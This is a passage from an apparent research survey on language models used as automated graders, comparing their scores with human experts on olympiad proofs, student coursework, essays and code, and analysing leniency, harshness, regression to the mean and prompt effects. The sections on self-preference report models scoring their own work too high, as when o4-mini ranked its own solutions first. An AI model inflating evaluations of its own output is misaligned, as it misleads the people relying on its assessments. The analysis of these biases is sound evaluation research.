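A grader that doesn't know the rest of the proof has little basis for this distinction. The step about the missing term looks minor until it leads to the consecutive gaps. Quoting a well-known theorem about real roots looks like progress, and the theorem does appear in the reference solution, but quoting it brings the argument no closer to the point where it could be used. Mahdavi and colleagues left this judgment to the grader. Their prompt defined a 2 as "minor progress" and a 3 as "partial progress" without specifying what counts as progress on the problem being graded.

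Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a grader that can prove the result one way may still be unable to determine whether a different approach could be completed. If it can't find the obstacle, giving a few points for effort may seem reasonable, but when the approach is a dead end, that score is nearly always too high.

Evidence from ProofBench supports this explanation. On problems where o3's own proofs earned 2 points or less, the grades it gave were 1.4 points higher without reference material than with it. On problems where its proofs earned at least 5, its grades were 0.9 points lower without the material. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of o3's ability, because other models also tend to write weaker proofs for problems that o3 can't solve. It still suggests that stronger models will overrate fewer failed attempts at problems they can solve, but that work at the limit of their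 ability will remain hard to grade.

Some systems avoid the middle of the scale. The judges in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* can only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. This stops them from choosing a safe middle score such as 3, but it also prevents them from matching experts who give 2 to 5. Even under the strictest acceptance rule, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

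### Checking for regression to the mean

Random errors alone can make a grader look generous to weak work and severe on good work, a statistical artefact called regression to the mean (see the section on measuring agreement). Bland and Altman (1994), in *Some examples of regression towards the mean*, explain that it occurs whenever someone selects an extreme group on one measure and then looks at another. The effect is larger when the two measures are more weakly correlated.

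Suppose two unbiased raters use a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores have the same spread, a mean of 3 and a correlation of 0.7. If the first rater gives a score of x, the expected score from the second is

3 + 0.7(x − 3)

and the apparent bias of the second rater is −0.3(x − 3). Where the first rater gave 1, the second gives 1.6 on average and looks 0.6 points too generous. Where the first gave 5, the second gives 4.4 and looks 0.6 points too severe. Swapping the raters produces the same result, so each appears generous to weak work when judged by the other. At a score of 3, the effect disappears.

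The invented grader's results depend heavily on how the items are sorted. The third column below groups them by the expert's score, and the fourth by the grader's.

| Score | Apparent bias of an unbiased rater | Invented grader, sorted by expert score | Invented grader, sorted by its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.50 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.76 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.39 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.51 |
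| 5 | −0.6 | −0.27 | +0.33 |

Near the middle of the scale, the grader's scores are 0.4 to 0.5 points too high whether the work is sorted by expert score or by the grader's own score, so that part of the bias is real. The two methods disagree at the ends of the scale. When the work is sorted by expert score, the grader seems to score too high at the bottom and too low at the top. Sorting by the grader's own score reverses this pattern, though the scores at the bottom seem only slightly too low.

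Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, recommend sorting by the average of the two measurements instead. For the invented grader, this gives a bias of +0.52 on outputs averaging 2 or 2.5, +0.59 on those averaging 3 or 3.5, and +0.03 on those averaging 4 or more. The grader overrates weak to middling work and scores good work about right. According to *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, however, this method requires both measurements to have errors of similar and constant size. If the reference has almost no error, sorting by the reference is better. A score agreed by a large panel may be nearly that accurate, but a score from one expert is not.

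The most direct check uses a second expert as a control. The first expert's scores sort the items into groups, and the second expert and the grader are then compared within each group:

excess credit at score k = (grader's average) − (second expert's average), over items to which the first expert gave k

Regression to the mean affects the second expert's average and the grader's average equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. If the second expert averages 1.6 and the grader averages 2.3 where the first expert gave 1, the grader appears to score 1.3 points too high. Of that, 0.6 points are an artefact and 0.7 are real excess. The result doesn't depend on how noisy the grader is, provided that its errors are independent of the first expert's and average zero. Repeating the comparison with the experts swapped and averaging the two results uses all the scores. The check can't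 reveal errors that both experts share.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied this idea to peer review at a large machine-learning conference. They used one randomly chosen human review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the remaining human reviews with reviews that showed signs of LLM help. For papers that the chosen review rated 3 or lower out of 10, the LLM-aided ratings were still 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the human ones. For medium and good papers, the difference was close to zero. When the researchers had GPT-4o write whole reviews, it rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. Weak papers therefore do get too much credit, and they get more of it when no person adjusts the model's rating.

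The proof studies did not use this control, but regression to the mean is too small to explain their results. It makes a grader look generous at one end of the scale and severe at the other, and these effects cancel out over a whole dataset. It therefore can't produce an overall bias of two points, as on the MathArena proofs. It also can't explain why the grader's scores there were so closely bunched. They rose by only 0.36 points for each extra point from the human graders, but would have risen by 0.67 if both sets of scores had been equally spread, with the same correlation.

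The experts in ProofBench agree too closely for the artefact to be large. If 87.5% of paired scores are within a point, each expert's random error has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. Assuming the scores are as spread out as MathArena's, an unbiased grader would then appear about 0.2 points too generous on proofs with a score of 0, and less on those with a 1 or 2. The observed difference of 1.7 points is also between two sets of scores by o3, so errors in the experts' scores do not directly affect it.

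Avoiding the ends of the scale is a separate tendency, not an artefact. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM graders bunched their scores near the centre, mostly when judging summaries and dialogue. A grader with only this tendency would underrate good work as much as it overrated weak work. In the proof studies, however, the graders mostly recognised correct proofs and gave too much credit to the others.

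### Bias also depends on who wrote the work

A model may also favour its own work, a tendency known as self-preference. To test for this, Ma and colleagues gave three models the reference solution and marking scheme and had them grade the ProofBench proofs that each of them had written. The table shows their bias relative to the experts.

| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
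|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points, far more than it overrated other models' proofs. Low quality does not explain this, because the experts scored DeepSeek-R1's proofs even lower and Gemini overrated those by only 0.45 points. But the other two graders were also generous to Gemini's proofs, so part of the bias comes from the proofs themselves. Gemini's bias on its own proofs was 1.24 points above its average bias on the other two sets, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave Gemini's proofs an advantage of 0.53 and 0.35 points. Subtracting the average of those two advantages from 1.24 leaves about 0.8 points of self-preference.

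The same calculation gives about 0.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.4 for o3. o3 scored its own proofs below the experts' ratings, but the other graders were even harder on them, relative to the other models' proofs. A negative bias on a model's own work therefore does not rule out self-preference. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error for these nine figures, so the smaller estimates are uncertain.

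Self-preference could also have affected the Shortlist results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and graded all 90 proofs. It can't be the main cause of the over-crediting that Mahdavi and colleagues found, because the bias was larger on the MathArena proofs, most of which other models wrote.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain which kinds of merchants carry a low or high risk of fraud, disputed payments and similar problems. Each model then scored all five explanations ten times on a scale up to 10, using criteria such as accuracy and practical value. An unusually large panel of 26 specialists from a payment network scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written each one. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the specialists' on average, and 0.43 points higher when the models did not know who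 had written each explanation either.

| Author of the explanation | Specialists' average | Average from the other four models | Author's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.39 | 9.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.13 | 8.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.57 | 9.34 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.37 | 9.08 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.31 | 8.52 |

The models that had not written an explanation overrated it in every case, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Gemini and Grok scored their own explanations a further 0.7 or 0.8 points higher, which was 1.14 and 1.03 points above the specialists' ratings. GPT-5.1 scored its own explanation almost exactly as the specialists did (−0.01), and Claude scored its own only 0.20 points higher than they did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the explanations reduced the difference between a model's own score and the other models' by about a quarter on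 average, but never changed its direction. Gemini and Grok also scored several other explanations generously, so part of their apparent self-preference is general leniency.

With 26 specialists, random error in the human averages is small. The study's main weakness is that it used only five explanations, all of which the specialists rated between 7.7 and 8.9. It is good evidence that these models overrate fairly good work in this field, but it included no bad work, so it can't show how much more they would overrate that.

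Leniency towards weak work can also look like self-preference. In the peer-review data, LLM-aided reviews gave scores 0.25 points higher than human reviews did for papers without signs of LLM help, and 0.63 points higher for papers with them. This 0.38-point difference could reflect leniency rather than favouritism, because the LLM-aided papers were more often weak and the LLM-aided reviews were lenient to weak papers in general. When Sharma, Joachims and Dean compared reviews of the same paper, the difference shrank to 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. It was not significant in any quality group either, although a separate regression still found some favouritism towards LLM-aided papers of middling quality.

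When a model grades work written by both people and models, its bias can put the people at a disadvantage. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) examines feedback written by teaching assistants and by an LLM. The LLM scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did and the machine-written feedback higher.

The 2025 USA olympiad study shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Petrov and colleagues concluded that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, favoured solutions by OpenAI models and gave them 41.3% more points. But the formula in the paper's appendix defines that percentage as a threshold, which the advantage would exceed only 5% of the time if the solutions were randomly relabelled. On average, o4-mini gave OpenAI's four models 8.5 more points out of 42 than the experts did, and the other seven models 2.8 more. The actual advantage is therefore 5.7 points, or about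 60% of o4-mini's average score, well above the threshold. The experts' averages for the two groups were almost equal, at 4.8 and 4.5, so general leniency towards weak work does not explain the difference.

A preference for models from the grader's own company may not explain it either, because by the same calculation Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave the OpenAI models an advantage of 4.8 points, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them only 1.9. The human judges noted that OpenAI's models generally wrote clear and well-structured solutions, while some solutions from competing models were chaotic. Both o4-mini and Claude may have been giving credit for presentation.

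Whatever the cause, it changed the ranking. The experts put the May version of DeepSeek-R1 first, with 12.6 points, and o4-mini fourth, with 8.0. When o4-mini was the grader, its own solutions came first with 15.9 points, and DeepSeek-R1 fell to fifth, behind o1-pro, an OpenAI model to which the experts had given 1.2 points.

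## When graders mark too low

LLM graders often score student coursework and exams lower than human markers do, in one course by more than 40 points out of 100. Whether a grader scores too high or too low depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt, and the same grader can score weak work too high and strong work too low.

### Seven graders and 56 student projects

The largest gap comes from an undergraduate statistics course in which students choose a question, find and analyse data, and write a short paper. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models mark 56 of these projects on 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total, and all seven gave lower marks on average than the teaching assistants.

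| Grader | Bias | MAE | Correlation with teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

The average over-credit per project is (MAE + bias)/2, and the average under-credit is (MAE − bias)/2. For GPT-6 Sol the over-credit is zero, so it scored practically every project below the teaching assistant's mark. Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4 points of over-credit and 10 of under-credit per project, so its bias looks small partly because its errors cancel out. Its ranking of the projects also agreed least with the teaching assistants' ranking, while the ranking by Opus 5.5, one of the harshest graders, agreed most.

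A gap between two sets of marks does not show which set is wrong, but lenient teaching assistants can't fully explain this one. GPT-6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 are about 42 points apart on nearly the same projects, so at least one of them must be off by 20 points or more on average, whatever the right marks are.

The set-up may also have lowered the models' scores. The models graded the students' projects with a slightly modified rubric and without an execution report, which records which scripts ran and whether the paper rendered. They did have this report when they graded projects written by other models. In the rubric for those projects, five items worth 21 of the 108 points earn nothing if the paper fails to render, and a grader with only the source files can't tell whether the paper rendered. Scoring all five items as zero would explain only about half of the gap for the three harshest models.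 The rubric also sets the total to zero for certain breaches, including any sign that the project is a class paper. Students' work could easily contain such signs, and these zeros would widen the gap if the teaching assistants applied the rule less strictly than the models.

The harsh graders could still give high marks. When they had the execution report, GPT-6 Sol scored one good model-written project at 92% and Opus 5.5 scored it at 82%. Their harshness also didn't make them good at catching errors. When Alexander replaced the main finding in the headline with a wrong one, GPT-6 Sol's average fell only to 87% and Opus 5.5's stayed at 82%. Across the model-written projects that every model graded, the graders' averages ranged from 55% to 78%. No person marked those projects, so nobody knows which end of the range is more accurate.

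To find out which scores were wrong, the instructor who wrote the rubric could mark a random sample of the student projects without seeing the model's or the teaching assistant's score. The instructor could then rule on each deduction that a model made and the teaching assistant did not. If the instructor upheld most of them, the teaching assistants were lenient. Grading the same projects again with the execution report would show how much of the gap came from leaving it out.

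### The same answers, scored in different directions

Models can err in different directions even when they grade identical answers. The three models in *Beyond Score Accuracy* graded the same 3,041 student answers against the same ideal answers, yet on average DeepSeek marked too low, Qwen marked too high and Gemini was almost unbiased. Gemini's bias was near zero because its over-credit and under-credit, each averaging about 0.6 points per answer on the 10-point scale, cancelled out. Bias also varied by topic. On questions about the Spring Boot framework, DeepSeek became slightly lenient and Qwen's bias rose from +1.28 to +2.27.

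Most models have marked school essays lower than human raters did. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 models score 1,400 English essays, each already scored by two trained raters. All 11 models scored below the raters' average on each of the four essay sets. The models' average shortfalls across the sets ranged from 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two raters differed from each other by only about 1%. On 977 Portuguese essays, 11 of 12 models scored below the human marks.

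A model's severity on one task is a poor guide to its severity on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest grader of the English essays but the mildest grader of the data-science projects. Habibullah and colleagues found an even clearer reversal using the same neutral prompt on two exams. On the computer-vision exam, worth 35 points, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 19.8, below the human markers' 25.3. On a machine-learning exam worth about 65 points, it gave an average of 40.5, above their 30.9.

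### The same faults, larger deductions

A grader can find the right faults and still deduct too much for them. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer. For solution quality, the two teaching assistants chose the same rubric item in 87% of cases, while the model matched the graduate assistants in 67% and the undergraduate assistants in 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the teaching assistants agreed in 93% of cases, but the model matched each group in 33%.

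When the teaching assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error, whereas the model's disagreements with them often came from choosing too low a rubric item for a real mistake, for instance by treating a minor error as a major one. The model also deducted points when students skipped steps that the course allows them to skip, or solved a problem very differently from the instructor. Such conventions are often unwritten, so a grader may be unable to infer them from the rubric and the instructor's solution alone. Mahinpei and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear which contributed most.

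The same model scored model-written solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad far too high, but those solutions were so poor that a grader could hardly have marked them too low.

Models also grade software diagrams too harshly, though the effect is milder. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compares six open models with teaching assistants on 92 UML class diagrams, which show the classes in a program and how they are related. The rubric had 40 criteria, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Most of the models marked lower than the teaching assistants. The harshest, Qwen3-80B, gave 0.087 points less per criterion, or about 3.5 points out of 40, and marked too low 5.6 times as often as it marked too high. Gemma3-27b was almost unbiased overall, but on some of the hardest criteria it gave credit where the teaching assistants gave none.

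The models had particular trouble with multiplicities, the labels that specify how many objects of one class can be linked to another. They often applied the rubric to these more literally than the teaching assistants did. But the teaching assistants looked at the drawings, while the models read a text version produced by a program that could not reliably connect a student's free-text notes to the relationships they described. The models may therefore have deducted some marks for information that was in the drawing but missing from the text.

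### How wording moves the score

Habibullah and colleagues tested how much a short instruction can change the marks on the computer-vision exam. Their default prompt already described the grader as "strict but fair". In the strict version, they described the grader as harsh and instructed it to give incomplete or faulty work the lowest score it could defend. They also added the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

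With this prompt, 14 of 17 open models left the usable range, which the researchers define as a mean absolute error below 8 points out of 35. That limit is about three times the gap between two human markers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average of 0.00 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still distinguished between students, but its average of 5.75 points was about 20 too low. Larger models were not consistently less affected.

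The errors came from the two instructions, not the harsh tone. In tests on three models, calling the grader harsh without adding the instructions changed the MAE by less than two points. Adding both instructions raised it to between 20 and 26. Mistral-Small-24B still failed when the prompt called it fair but kept the instructions. The ban on partial credit alone made Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B give nearly every student zero.

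That ban contradicts a rubric that awards partial credit. The ban also depends on whether the code runs, which these graders could not check because they only read it. In two runs that the researchers examined by hand, the model followed the rubric and listed partial credit in its explanations for 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero, but applied the ban when scoring them.

The leading commercial models changed less. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.5's MAE rose from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, so both stayed within the usable range.

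On the machine-learning exam, the strict prompt increased the error of ten open models but reduced it for seven. Under the default prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, so the strict prompt could offset part of that bias. Whether a lenient prompt helped GPT-5.4 depended on the exam. It reduced the model's MAE from 4.69 to 2.69 on the computer-vision exam, where the model had been marking too low, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the machine-learning exam.

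Lenient wording had more encouraging results on a mathematics exam. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six configurations of commercial models mark 28 discrete mathematics exams with two prompts. The stricter prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal one allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but told the model not to infer missing reasoning.

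The liberal prompt reduced the average error in total scores for all six configurations, including from 12.7 to 8.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18.4 to 13.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that the stricter prompt mostly produced marks that were too low, although the study measures only the size of the errors, not their direction. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after preliminary grading proved too harsh, so its success is weak evidence that liberal wording would help on other exams. But the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 exams, that fall could be due to chance, but smaller errors do not guarantee a better ranking.

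### The pull towards the middle of the scale

Some graders avoid both ends of the scale, a habit called central tendency, so they mark strong work too low and weak work too high. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes this pattern in 761 psychology essays from three British universities. On average, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash all gave several points less than examiners did to essays the examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays marked at 50. Their marks were closest to the examiners' between the upper 50s and low 60s, near the centre of the range of marks.

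Rangel and Davalos (2026) found the same pattern in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, where 18 open models scored 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. Of the models' scores, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models' overall biases ranged from −0.49 to +0.28, and 12 of the 18 scored lower than the human raters on average. Kimi-K2.6 had a bias of only −0.01 but avoided the ends of the scale as much as the others.

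Regression to the mean explains only part of this. The human raters' QWK with each other is 0.745 on this dataset, and the average human score in the sample is 2.94. If we treat 0.745 as a correlation, essays that one rater scored 6 should average about 5.2 from a second rater, and those scored 1 should average about 1.5. The models' averages were much closer to the middle, although the average for the top score is based on only ten essays.

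The human raters and the models disagreed partly about length. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models' scores. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. The human raters may have overvalued length, in which case some of the models' apparent severity towards long essays was justified. In the University of Cambridge study, by contrast, the models gave too much credit for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences.

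Central tendency also occurs outside essays. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tests models on 597 clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings at each score from 0 to 5. The models tended to raise a 0 to a 1 and lower a 5 to a 4. Showing GPT-5 five scored examples of each grade did not remove the effect, and neither did taking the clinical terms out of the prompt. But an image model trained on human scores came within one point of the reference about as often as GPT-5 did, and its scores were spread much like the reference scores, so the scale doesn't force graders towards the middle.

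This effect also does not occur with every kind of essay. Sunkavalli used the second trained rater of the English essays to rule out regression to the mean. The pull towards the middle remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent from one and reversed in a set of long narratives.

### What separates generous from severe cases

Experiments on the same work show that the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the reference solution can each determine whether a grader is generous or severe. On the computer-vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that removing the reference solution changed the bias of Gemini's cheapest model from −1.78 to +3.30. In Lin's experiment with exam answers, scores also rose when the graders had neither the rubric nor the official answer. Reference solutions may therefore contribute to severity on coursework by making every departure from them look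 like a fault, but this is conjecture. They don't always make graders severe, since o3-mini overscored the olympiad solutions even with a reference solution.

Whether a grader marks too low also depends on the quality of the work. A grader that strongly favors middle scores will mark failed attempts too high and good ones too low. There is good evidence for this effect in essay grading. We don't know whether it explains most of the difference between results for olympiad proofs and student coursework, because the studies also differ in subject, rubric and choice of grader.

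It is still conjecture that language models generally mark people's work too low and other models' work too high. The LLM rater in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* did favour machine-written feedback, and it underrated teaching assistants' feedback especially for how well it acknowledged students' work and guided them. But most open models were too generous with the students' machine-learning exams, and in the German law cases, GPT-5.4-mini's bias was close to zero for solutions by people and by AI systems. To test whether authorship determines the direction of the bias, experts and graders would need to score student and model work of similar quality on the same task.

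Newer models are not consistently harsher or milder than older ones. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 on the 1,000-point scale, but Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. In the other three pairs, the newer model was milder in one and harsher in two.

More capable models might be stricter because they notice more faults. In Alexander's study, the two models that wrote the best projects, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also graded students most harshly. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the quality of their own projects and their severity towards students was 0.75. But GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the worst projects and was still harsher than three of the others, and seven models on one assignment are too few to establish a link. On the computer-vision exam, the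 most accurate grader, Gemini 3 Flash, was almost unbiased.

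## Errors that experts catch and graders credit

LLM graders often identify the error that led an expert to mark work down, but still give most of the credit. A confusion matrix shows how many items a grader over-credits, but finding out why requires reading the cases where the grader and the expert disagree.

### How to read a disagreement

The best items to start with are those where the grader's and expert's scores differ most. For each one, the reader identifies the fault for which the expert deducted the most marks and looks for it in the grader's written reason. The grader may have missed the fault, noted it but treated it as minor, or counted it as a merit. The proof about odd integers, where the student used k for both numbers and an expert gave a 3, can illustrate all three.

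| Kind of error | What the grader writes about the repeated letter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Nothing | 5 |
| Seen but judged minor | It is a slip of notation | 4 |
| Mistaken for a merit | Using one letter keeps the proof short | 5 |

A grader that misses faults needs help finding them, but one that finds them and gives credit anyway needs clearer rules about how much each fault should lower the score.

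The same errors can occur with a laboratory protocol. Suppose one tests whether a drug slows cell growth. The treated cells receive the drug dissolved in a solvent, and the control cells receive nothing. An expert would object that the solvent alone might slow growth. A grader might not mention the control, might call a solvent-only control an optional improvement, or might praise the protocol for including untreated cells. The audit of protocol scores for *LabCompiler* compared only averages, so it can't show whether graders miss faults like this one.

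The expert's score may be wrong, and such mistakes are more common among the largest gaps between expert and grader, because a wrong expert score creates a gap even when the grader is right. *RealMath-Eval* reviewed its disagreements and corrected some of the teachers' marks, as well as errors in the transcription of students' handwriting. The grader's written reason also may not be what produced its score. Wahi points out that a grader that has to write its score first then generates a reason to justify it. Finally, the largest gaps show how a grader fails, but measuring how often it fails takes a random sample.

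### Faults the grader does not mention

In Wahi's code-quality study, one backend service requested memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would run out of memory and crash under sustained load. The human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the language model gave it a 4 and praised its idiomatic code and conventional names.

In another case, part of a user interface subscribed to events when it started but did not unsubscribe when the program removed it. This fault makes memory use grow and leaves old code responding to events for screens that no longer exist. The grader gave the code 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2. Wahi does not quote the grader's explanation, so it is unclear whether the grader missed the fault or detected it but gave it little weight.

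Both faults are omissions. Each line can look normal, and a reader notices the problem only by working out what the program will do after running for hours. Proofs can have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues describe a proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a 2023 Asian Pacific olympiad problem. It builds an elaborate argument about paths but never checks that the paths don't cross. The argument fails without that check, but the grader gave it substantial credit.

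Ma and colleagues manually read 50 ProofBench proofs scored by their best grader, which combines five runs of o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme. They chose proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts by two points or more. Some over-credited proofs closely followed the layout of the marking scheme, with the expected sections, lemmas and final condition, but their central claim was false. In one, o3 had rewritten a key condition incorrectly, so that a range of values seemed to satisfy it. The researchers do not say how many of the 50 proofs fit each pattern.

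Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs on which the scores o3 gave with and without reference material differed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation concealed a fundamental logical error. One was o3's own proof for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition. Without the reference material, o3 graded it "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points, but with the material it identified a key inequality that fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point. These gaps are between two sets of scores from the same model, so the 80% does not measure how often graders and experts disagree for this reason.

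Work with obvious faults is easier to grade. On the mostly worthless proofs by two small models, the best grader's mean absolute error was 0.43 points, compared with 0.93 on the main dataset. Proofs in the main dataset came from stronger models and more often combined real progress with a serious fault.

### Faults the grader names and forgives

In other ProofBench cases, the grader flagged a problem but misjudged its seriousness. DeepSeek-R1's proof for a 2024 problem depends entirely on the false claim that a certain function is never negative. Ma and colleagues found that the grader often treated such false claims as missing justification and gave partial credit.

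When a solution states a claim without proof, the grader has to test the claim, for example by trying a few values, because the missing proof doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. A small deduction may be fair for a true claim, since the writer could add the proof, but a false claim can't be proved.

The best evidence that graders give students credit despite faults in their work comes from *RealMath-Eval*. It contains 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometric functions, sequences and derivatives. Four models graded typed versions of the answers using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric, and had to give their reasons before the score. For comparison, a range of mostly small models wrote 224 answers to the same problems in the role of a student, and human experts marked these in the same way.

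| Grader | Students' answers: exact agreement | Students' answers: off by 2 points or more | Models' answers: exact agreement | Models' answers: off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second human marker scored 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first scores and matched them exactly on 82%. The other nine scores differed by one point each, for a mean squared difference of 0.18. People could therefore apply the rubric consistently, so unclear criteria can't explain most of the graders' errors.

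All four graders did worse on students' answers than on models' answers, the reverse of the result for German law cases. The researchers found that students' errors were more varied than the models' and harder for a language model to predict. When they rewrote 72 badly misgraded student answers in a standard format, 89% of the scores were still off by two points or more, so untidy presentation is not the main cause. Only the students' answers were transcribed from handwriting, so transcription errors may also contribute a little, although the researchers screened for them.

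Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by at least two points on 64 of the students' answers. A language model labeled each error with a proposed cause, and human experts corrected the labels.

| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much to deduct for a mistake in calculation or copying | 26 |
| Gaps in the logic, such as an unproved condition | 20 |
| Skipped steps or unusual formatting | 18 |
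| A valid method that is not in the rubric | 0 |

These categories do not match the three kinds of error exactly, since a grader may miss a logical gap or detect it but still give credit. But the largest group concerns how many points a mistake should lose, not whether the mistake is there. In these cases, the grader often gave credit for later work that relied on the mistake.

In one of the four cases that *RealMath-Eval* describes in detail, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then answer several questions about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a "Major Error" but gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini also pointed out that the wrong function has the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval, so the student's final inequality was correct by coincidence.

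This disagreement is partly about marking policy. Many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier slip, so that a student does not lose every later mark for one mistake. A score of 2 would look harsh under that policy. The experts here applied a stricter rule, which a grader needs to be given to match their scores.

Another student had to find when a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and then calculate a sum. The student checked only the first three terms and left one term out of the sum. Gemini identified both errors and deducted one point for the first and three for the second. Its score was 10 out of 14, and the expert's was 5.

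A third answer contained no wrong result. The student stated that the three sides of a triangle are all 3 "by the Law of Cosines" but did not show the algebra. The conclusion follows because the student had already shown that one side is 3 and the other two add up to 6, and the law then implies that those two are equal. Gemini gave full marks and wrote that the statement implied the missing step. The expert gave 9 out of 14 because the student had skipped this and other steps that the rubric required.

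### Faults the grader praises

Wahi's third software case is a utility library with two serious faults. Its source code contained passwords or keys for a live system, which anyone able to read the code could use. The library also caught every error during data parsing and discarded it without logging it. The grader gave the library 4 out of 5 and described its error handling as defensive.

Defensive code anticipates and handles failures, for example by rejecting bad input and recording why. Code that discards every error looks similar, because it also surrounds risky operations with error handling, but it hides failures from the people who need to fix them. The grader had examined the error handling closely enough to describe it, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped. Wahi gives no expert score for this case, so it is unknown how much too high the grader's score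 was.

A similar mistake occurred in the remaining case from *RealMath-Eval*, a problem that asks which first term makes a sequence geometric. The student assumed that the sequence is geometric, concluded that the first term must be 1, and stopped. This rules out every other first term but doesn't prove that 1 works. Gemini described the answer as an efficient alternative to the reference method and gave it 7 points out of 14, all for this part, while the expert gave it 1 point.

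In both cases, the grader gave credit for a familiar form without checking that it served its usual purpose. Such errors are easy to miss when reading disagreements between graders and experts, because the grader's reason contains no criticism. To find them, the reader has to compare each item of praise with the expert's objections.

### A controlled test with planted faults

In individual cases, people can disagree about which fault mattered most. Trojan-Bench(H), the set of 48 olympiad proofs, reduces this problem because Ospanov and colleagues added the faults themselves. For each problem from the 2025 USA olympiad, they matched the parts of a correct solution to the marking scheme and inserted faults that should lead to particular deductions. The two experts graded the proofs independently, then agreed on a final grade for each.

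| Type of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 |
| Theorem that does not apply | 18 |
| Conceptual error, such as a wrong construction | 12 |
| Computational slip | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 6 |

The count also includes six entries with no fault, presumably solutions that the researchers left intact. Faults in the basic steps lose the most marks, because later steps depend on them.

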